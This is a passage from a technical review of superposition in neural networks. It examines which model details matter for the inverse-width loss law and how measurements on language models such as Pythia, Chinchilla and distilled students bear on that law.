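They also found that, in the new solution, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds to ten to twelve features. The output weights approximately invert the input weights, so the network can identify a feature from the set of neurons it activates. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output was the second feature in every case they tried. The outputs are somewhat too small, because shrinking them reduces the interference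 that each active feature causes in the outputs for other features.

Most of the remaining detail in the weights made little difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the assignment of neurons to features but replaced all the weights with a description using three adjustable numbers. The loss rose by only 13%, whereas the naive solution's loss was about 28 times that of the trained network. A hand-designed assignment did equally well if its sets of neurons overlapped as little as possible, while random assignments that didn't minimize overlap had up to twice the trained network's loss. The loss therefore depends on how much the sets overlap, but hardly on which neurons serve which feature.

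The loss is a relevant detail for this task, since changing its exponent from 2 to 2.5 changes the kind of solution the network learns. It seems to matter much less for storage, where networks already share dimensions under squared error. If the two-feature calculation is repeated with fourth powers, the threshold for small r and extremely rare features rises from about 2r to about 3r, so only the coefficient changes. The cross-entropy loss of language models also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it might encourage sharing too, but none of the three papers tests this.

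The effect of one detail can depend on another. The random directions produced a misleading advantage when the network had a residual connection, but without that connection, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same solution whether or not they used the random directions. Testing only the network without the residual connection would have made the random directions seem irrelevant.

### Solutions that training does not reach

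Phase diagrams usually show the best solution, or the best of several training runs, but a particular network may reach a different one. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using six features in two dimensions with exactly one feature active at a time. The loss is locally flat where the features are arranged in certain regular polygons, so training can stall there. A hexagon, which stores all six features, has a loss of about 0.048. A pentagon that leaves one out has a loss of 0.069, or 0.062 if the network outputs the missing feature's average value.

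Chen and colleagues compared Bayesian learning with ordinary training on the same kind of data. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. It favors the simpler pentagon when there are few examples and the hexagon when there are more. Their theory predicted the switch at about 600 examples, and in their simulations it happened between 600 and 700. Ordinary training on 1,000 examples, starting near a square, moved in sudden steps from squares to pentagons. They never saw it continue to the hexagon, although they think it might occasionally do so.

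In a follow-up, Neubauer and Assis trained 4,000 such networks at ten levels of sparsity. Half started at a hexagon and half at a square with random noise added. The hexagon was the best solution for the sparsest data, but networks that started from a square seldom found it. Many had a feature with tiny weights and a large negative bias, which stayed inactive and stopped learning. A few extra runs with larger training steps found the hexagon more often, so the outcome depends on the training settings as well as the starting point.

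Neubauer and Assis also found a hexagon that Chen and colleagues had not analysed, with directions of length √2 and biases of −1, and called it the global minimum. This is true for Neubauer and Assis's data, in which an active feature always has the value 1. The active feature's readout is 2 − 1 = 1 and its neighbours' readouts are 1 − 1 = 0, so the network makes no error on inputs with one feature. But Chen and colleagues used values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which give the same hexagon a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, worse than their pentagon's. The distribution of feature values therefore affects which lengths and biases are best, even for the same shape.

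Starting weights probably matter less in larger networks, at least for the total loss. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two dimensions much harder to train than networks with three. In Guo and colleagues' wide networks, the starting weights had little effect on the fraction of features represented. Olah and colleagues compared two networks trained from different random starting weights and found that the weights linking each feature to itself matched, while those produced by interference did not. Chance appears to determine which features overlap but to have little effect on how well the network performs.

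A network's initial weights can also make several features share a neuron, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which this happened. Someone who saw only the trained network could wrongly attribute the sharing to sparsity and limited width.

### Testing variants and deriving results

A single variant can show that a detail is relevant, as the change from squared error to the fourth power does, but successful variants can't prove that a detail is irrelevant, however many there are, because the next one might fail. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's results for five exponents above 2 make it likely that an exponent of 5 would also work, but they don't guarantee the same for a loss of another form or a network with many layers.

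Even the ReLU, which seems essential in one set of experiments, may matter only as one way to separate features that overlap. *Alternative Models of Superposition* presents toy models in which superposition does not rely on a nonlinearity applied to each output separately.

A derivation can cover variants that nobody has trained, as long as they meet its assumptions. Two examples are the lower bound on squared overlaps and Cowsik and colleagues' argument about sums of many small contributions. But neither covers attention, and the sums in Cowsik and colleagues' argument need not follow a bell curve when features are strongly correlated.

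*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* partially derives how training proceeds by analyzing a linear network in two extreme cases. When feature directions are random and evenly spread, they mix the features so thoroughly that training follows a common course. When the directions are chosen to reinforce one another, learning speeds up. The networks in the paper's experiments lie between these extremes, so the derivation makes the common course plausible for them but does not establish it.

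### Renormalization applied to neural networks

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, use renormalization itself to sort the details of a neural network. They start with infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. What such a network learns can be split into modes, which are patterns it learns separately, ordered from easiest to hardest. They assume that the strength of the modes falls as a power law, for example as 1/k^1.2 for the k-th mode. More data lets the network learn more modes. In this example, ten times as much data lets it learn about 6.8 times as many.

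Just as physicists average over blocks of spins, they average over the hardest modes, which the network cannot yet learn. They then rescale the numbering of the remaining modes to cover the original range, and repeat. At each round they can check whether a small change to the network grows or shrinks.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a term in the fourth power of the error, which can represent either an addition to the loss or a correction for the finite width of real networks. In physics, such a term usually has a single exponent that gives its rate of growth. Here the modes are discrete and the term links all of them, so the researchers can only give a range, which they call a scaling interval. The term is relevant if the whole range is positive and irrelevant if the whole range is negative. In one case the range is 1.4 to 2.4, so each halving of the number of modes multiplies the term's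 effect by 2.6 to 5.3.

The term is relevant by this test, but its effect on the loss fades as the amount of data grows. The averaging stops when only learnable modes are left, and more data makes more modes learnable, so there are fewer rounds of averaging in which the term can grow. With enough data, networks with and without the term have the same scaling exponent. The fading can be slow. In one example, the formulas imply that halving the term's contribution relative to the rest of the loss takes about 64 times as much data.

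This comes close to the demonstration that Batterman and Rice describe, and the same counting of powers can classify terms that nobody has simulated.

The derivation by Peraza Coppola and colleagues does not carry over directly to superposition, because it starts from an infinitely wide network, where features do not compete for dimensions and so have no reason to overlap. It treats finite width and nonlinear effects as weak corrections, whereas the toy model needs a narrow layer and a strong nonlinearity to store more features than it has dimensions. They say that a similar derivation applies to transformers, but it would start from a comparable limit.

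Using the fourth power of the error can have very different effects in different setups. Adding it weakly to the loss of a very wide network does not change the exponent once there is enough data. But replacing squared error with it in a network with a layer of 50 neurons led the network to compute all its features instead of half of them.

The averaging also needs an order, such as the ordering of modes from easy to hard. Equally frequent features have no such order, yet the inverse-width law holds for them too. The derivation also concerns the amount of data rather than width. A version for superposition might average over the rarest features, replace the interference they cause with random noise, and adjust the width to compensate. One could then calculate whether a correlation between the remaining features grows or fades with each round of averaging.

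The table sorts changes to the toy model by their effect on a particular behaviour. A detail is relevant here if changing it removes the behaviour or alters its form, and irrelevant if changing it affects only a coefficient or the position of a boundary.

| Detail changed | Behaviour | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features occur together | Rare enough features are always worth storing | Relevant | Two-feature calculation |
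| Features occur together | Loss falls as 1/m | Possibly irrelevant | Rough estimate |
| Values of active features | Threshold proportional to r | Irrelevant if their mean square is finite | Two-feature calculation |
| Feature frequencies | Loss falls as 1/m | Irrelevant up to an α of about 1.5 | Experiments and a geometric argument |
| Activation density | Loss falls as 1/m | Irrelevant in wide enough networks | Experiments and an approximate theory |
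| Weight decay | Network represents all its features | Relevant if strong | Experiments |
| ReLU removed | Features overlap in the original toy model | Relevant | Derivation |
| Squared error replaced by a higher power | Neurons compute all features, not half | Relevant | Experiments with five exponents |
| Random directions, with a residual connection | Network beats the naive solution | Relevant | Algebra and experiments |
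| Random directions, without a residual connection | Neurons are shared among all features | Irrelevant | Experiments |
| Starting weights, six features | Which polygon the network learns | Relevant | Experiments |
| Individual weights, large networks | Total loss | Irrelevant if overall interference stays the same | Derivation and experiments |
| Attention and many layers | Loss falls as 1/m | Unknown | Assumed in the formula for the whole loss |

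## What measurements on language models show

No derivation yet shows that the inverse-width law still holds in models with attention and stacked layers, so the case for putting language models in the same universality class as the toy models rests on measurements. Researchers have mostly checked whether directions overlap by the predicted amount and whether loss falls as 1/m, where m is the model's width. A more demanding test would identify which features a model drops, which it stores in overlapping directions, and which it gives their own directions.

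### Overlaps in the output matrix

A language model ends with an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token scores higher when the final activation vector lines up better with its row. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats these rows as feature directions and examines four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

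No row in any of these models had shrunk to zero, so every token has a direction. Because the tokens far outnumber the dimensions, the researchers count this as strong superposition. They also found that the squared overlap between rows, averaged over all pairs, falls roughly as 1/m, though they call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a random matrix also has nonzero rows with an average squared overlap of 1/m. Still, the overlaps would have been larger if training had squeezed the token directions into a small part of the space, so the result suggests that training does not crowd them badly. It does not show that training spreads them out as it does in the toy model.

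Training produces a more specific pattern in the toy networks. Their frequent features have longer directions, and unless frequencies are very uneven, the overlaps among those directions vary less than they would by chance. One could look for the same pattern in an output matrix, since token frequencies are easy to count. The researchers measured token frequencies and row lengths but did not compare them token by token.

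### Loss against width

The same researchers measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^a + L_rest

All the models share C and a. L_rest covers everything that does not depend on size and takes a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The inferred exponent for Chinchilla, a large set of models that DeepMind trained to find the best balance between model size and data, was 0.88 ± 0.06. This is the product of 0.35 and 2.52, because Chinchilla's loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and that number grows as m^2.52.

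Both values are close to 1, though 0.91 is a little more than two standard errors below it. The stated error is probably too small because the points are not independent. Each model has one loss for each of the four text collections, and a model that happened to train badly would do worse on all of them.

The exponent also depends on the fitted value of the limiting loss. Suppose three models, each twice as wide as the last, have losses 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 above the true limit, so the excess loss is inversely proportional to width. If the fitted limit is 0.05 too low, the excesses become 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15, and the exponent appears to be about 0.8 instead of 1.

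A larger problem is that the wider models in these families are also deeper. Among the bigger ones, the number of parameters grows roughly as m³, so depth grows roughly in proportion to width. If the loss depended only on depth, as 1/ℓ for ℓ layers, it would therefore also fall as 1/m. The researchers recognise that their exponent mixes the two effects and argue that both should be similar in size in well-proportioned models. The value of 0.91 therefore reflects width and depth growing together, and is only indirect evidence about the effect of width.

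### Separating width from depth

Later fits give width and depth separate terms. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted such a formula to about 200 losses reconstructed from the Chinchilla experiments, leaving all the exponents free. They chose Chinchilla because most open model families vary too little in width and depth to determine every term.

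Liu and Gore instead fixed the exponents at their predicted values and fitted only the coefficients, using fits with free exponents as a check. For each of the eight Pythia models, they extrapolated the training curve to estimate the loss after unlimited training. They then excluded the two smallest models and used the other six estimates to fit the width coefficient, the depth coefficient and the irreducible loss. Fitting three parameters to six points is unlikely to expose a wrong exponent. Liu and Gore accept that the Pythia results are less conclusive about width and depth than about training time.

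| Models | Fit by | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Exponent for data or training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Pythia | *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | 0.91 ± 0.04 | Not separated | Not fitted |
| Chinchilla, about 200 losses | Liu and colleagues | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, 235 losses | Liu and Gore | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
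| Pythia, six largest models | Liu and Gore | Fixed at 1 | Fixed at 1 | 0.31 to 0.37, from four models |
| Farseer, 324 losses | Liu and Gore | Cannot be separated | Cannot be separated | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

In Farseer, a model family from 2025, width is always the same multiple of depth, so fitting cannot separate their effects. Liu and Gore could test only the combined effect, using the number of parameters. The predicted exponent is 1/3, and a fit with the exponent left free gave 0.30 ± 0.01. They call this broadly consistent, although it is more than three standard errors below the prediction.

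Chinchilla provides the best evidence for a separate width term, but the exponent depends on which points go into the fit. Two fits to largely the same losses gave 0.98 and 0.87, a gap larger than either stated error. Most Chinchilla models also have similar ratios of width to depth. Liu and Gore estimate that changing this ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the avoidable loss, which makes it hard to work out how much of the loss comes from width and how much from depth.

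In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) ran a cleaner experiment that kept depth fixed at 16 layers and varied width. They trained models of four widths on 6.4 billion tokens each.

| Width | Loss | Fall from previous width | Fall expected from 1/m, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.929 | | |
| 512 | 3.435 | 0.494 | |
| 1,024 | 3.128 | 0.307 | 0.247 |
| 1,536 | 3.049 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

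The inverse-width law fits the four losses fairly well. But fitting only the first three gives an exponent of about 0.7, and fitting only the last three gives about 1.45, so four single training runs cannot determine the exponent. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) compares Pythia models that share a depth, including two with 32 layers and widths of 2,560 and 4,096, but it measures the geometry of their gradients and does not fit their loss.

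Fahim and Karim's results on depth are harder to reconcile with Liu and Gore's formula. A model with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 had a loss of 2.417, while one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 had a loss of 2.298. The 16-layer models imply a width coefficient of roughly 250 to 300. With that coefficient, the narrower model's loss should be at most about 0.03 higher, even if its extra layers didn't help, but it was 0.12 higher.

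Fahim and Karim think that the training signal fades before it reaches the early layers of a deep model. If so, the loss is not simply a sum of separate terms for width and depth. Liu and Gore could again answer that their formula describes only well-trained models. The result is weak evidence because it comes from one run per model and the paper gives two different parameter counts for the 64-layer model.

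### Other explanations of an exponent near 1

Even a precise exponent of 1 would not show that superposition causes it. Shi and colleagues point out that the 2025 measurements cover only the output matrix and use tokens as the features. A property such as being in French has no row in that matrix. The intermediate layers, which represent such properties, could hold many more features than there are tokens and arrange them differently.

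Mechanisms other than superposition can also produce an exponent of 1. According to *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), the predictions of a very wide network vary around those of an infinitely wide one, with a variance proportional to 1/m. This adds a term proportional to 1/m to the loss, whether or not features overlap. *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* (2024) derives the same exponent from parts of a network that perform the same task. Their errors are independent, so they partly cancel when averaged.

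The 2025 superposition paper replies that these explanations mainly suit networks with spare capacity, whereas language models have far more to represent than they have dimensions. This is plausible, but it assumes that the shortage of dimensions is what limits the loss. Researchers in other fields have used variance to explain similar exponents. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of about 1 for models of molecules and attributes it to variance. That exponent is for the number of parameters, so the exponent for width would be larger.

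Weak superposition could also produce the measured value if the frequency of a model's i-th most common feature fell as about 1/i^1.9. Token frequencies fall much more slowly, but the frequencies of the model's other features might fall that fast.

The fits do count against one explanation, the linear model of Enoch and Dohmatob. When token frequencies fall as 1/i, the model's error due to limited width is proportional to ln(n/m), where n is the vocabulary size and m is much smaller than n. A power-law fit with a free limit would give such a curve an exponent close to zero, far from 0.9. So if tokens are the right features to count, language models do not behave like this model.

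For depth, some evidence concerns the mechanism as well as the exponent. Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M turns the activation vector. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all turned it by similarly small angles. Across the Pythia family, the average turn per layer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth, and the changes made by neighbouring layers were only weakly related. This fits the proposal that layers average out one another's errors.

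Comparable evidence for width would have to show that interference causes the loss. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. Another test would be to change the overlaps while keeping the width fixed. The 2025 paper mentions nGPT as a possible case of stronger superposition improving a model. nGPT keeps activation vectors and the rows of weight matrices at length 1, and it trains faster. But this constraint also affects the rest of the network, so the improvement could have another cause.

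### Narrow students of a wider teacher

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) comes closer to testing the phase diagram, because it concerns features that a model has no room for. Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Sarkar and Deka argue that a student below a critical width must drop some of the teacher's features, starting with the least important, and that the summed importance of the dropped features sets a floor on the loss that further training cannot lower. Their critical width is E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Guo and colleagues later derived the same expression up to a constant factor.

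Sarkar and Deka used Pythia-410M as the teacher and estimated its features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted 28,665 features in use at layer 12, with about 218 active on a typical token. These counts give a critical width of 1,065, slightly more than the teacher's width of 1,024.

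The feature count, n, is somewhat uncertain. The autoencoder had 32,768 slots and used nearly nine-tenths of them, so a larger one might well have found more features. But the critical width depends on n only through a logarithm, so doubling n would raise it by 14% if E stayed the same. Errors in E matter more, and E depends on how strongly the autoencoder penalises active features. For layer 8, the paper gives the number of active features as about 7,400 in one place and 235 in another.

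They trained five students, all with 24 layers like the teacher. The loss measures how far a student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

| Student width | Loss per token | Estimated features dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.320 | 25,219 |
| 256 | 1.008 | 21,773 |
| 512 | 0.733 | 14,881 |
| 768 | 0.652 | 7,989 |
| 1,024 | 0.586 | 1,097 |

Narrower students did worse, as predicted. Sarkar and Deka treat a loss of 0.586 as a baseline that does not depend on width. After rescaling, their predicted floors closely match the rest of the loss.

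The widest student has the same design as the teacher, so with the right weights it could copy the teacher exactly and have a loss of zero. Its remaining loss must come from limited training, which makes it hard to accept that baseline as a limit of the architecture. The students trained on about half a billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the number used to train the teacher. Training the narrowest student for a third longer lowered its loss by 2.8%, so the losses of the narrow students may reflect incomplete training as well as their limited width.

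Sarkar and Deka also fitted the losses with a power law whose exponent is 0.47. In this second fit, the part of the loss that does not depend on width is only 0.13. Both fits look excellent, but they give very different estimates of how much of the loss a wider student could avoid, and five points are too few to show which estimate is right.

An exponent of 0.47 is compatible with the inverse-width law, because all five students were narrower than the estimated critical width, and the toy model's loss falls more slowly below that width. With no wider students, the experiment could not show a change of behaviour at the critical width. Guo and colleagues cite the result as consistent with their theory, and it does not support a stronger claim.

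The formula's results on toy networks are also mixed. Across 48 settings, its predictions correlated at 0.93 with the actual floors. The paper also reports a "MAPE" of 93.9% as a sign of accuracy, but MAPE normally means mean absolute percentage error, and an error that high would be very poor.

### Which features does a narrow model drop?

Sarkar and Deka assumed that students drop the least important features, but did not check individual features. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, for six broad properties such as being in French, containing code or being a legal text. Even in the narrowest student, accuracy changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They conclude that the lost features must be fine-grained. Losing fine-grained features would fit the phase diagram, but so would keeping most of them with heavy interference.

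The output matrices show that language models represent every token, and that each token's representation overlaps with others. Tokens are a special case because a language model has to assign a probability to every one. None of the studies discussed here establishes whether language models drop other rare or unimportant features, store them with overlap or give them separate directions. Guo and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to test their predictions in language models, but leave this to later work.

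Such a test would face a difficulty that the toy model avoids. If a rare feature is missing from a sparse autoencoder, the language model may have dropped it, or the autoencoder may have failed to find it. The autoencoder can also split one feature into several. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

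Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing the features in advance. They could list people whose names appear in the training text at known rates, from very common to very rare, and probe models of several widths for facts about them. If narrow models drop rare features, the probes should fail first for the rarest names. If the models store all the features with overlap, the probes should still work but make more errors when other features are active. A successful probe would not prove that the model uses the information, so they would also have to alter that information inside the model and see whether the output changes.

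### Frontier models in late 2026

The families in these fits range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Farseer, and the largest models have about 70 billion parameters. None of the fits includes a frontier model of late 2026. To add one, researchers would need its width, depth and loss on a fixed text, and the same figures for smaller models trained the same way. They would also need its output matrix to measure the overlaps and its internal activations to estimate feature statistics. Outsiders can measure most of this themselves if the model's weights are downloadable, but for a closed model they depend on what the developer publishes.

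The law would also be harder to test on very wide models. With the coefficient that Liu and Gore fitted to Chinchilla, doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 would lower the loss by only about 0.02, which a small difference in the training data could hide. The 2025 paper adds that developers seem to have increased depth more than width between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, and that depth should therefore matter more in models of that size.

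Liu and Gore predict that the exponents will stay the same in mixture-of-experts models, but their own fits do not test this. They think the depth coefficient is most likely to change. These models would be a useful test because adding experts increases the number of parameters without adding dimensions to the activation vector that passes between layers. One could train them at several widths with the number of experts fixed, then repeat the experiment with more experts. A clearly different width exponent would count against Liu and Gore's proposal.

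Liu and Gore's formula describes pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to earn rewards, for example for correct answers. The formula does not relate reward to width, so a different exponent for reward would not refute it. Researchers could still measure the overlaps and the loss on ordinary text before and after reinforcement learning, in models of several widths. If the loss no longer fell as 1/m after reinforcement learning, the universality class would cover models only at the end of pre-training.
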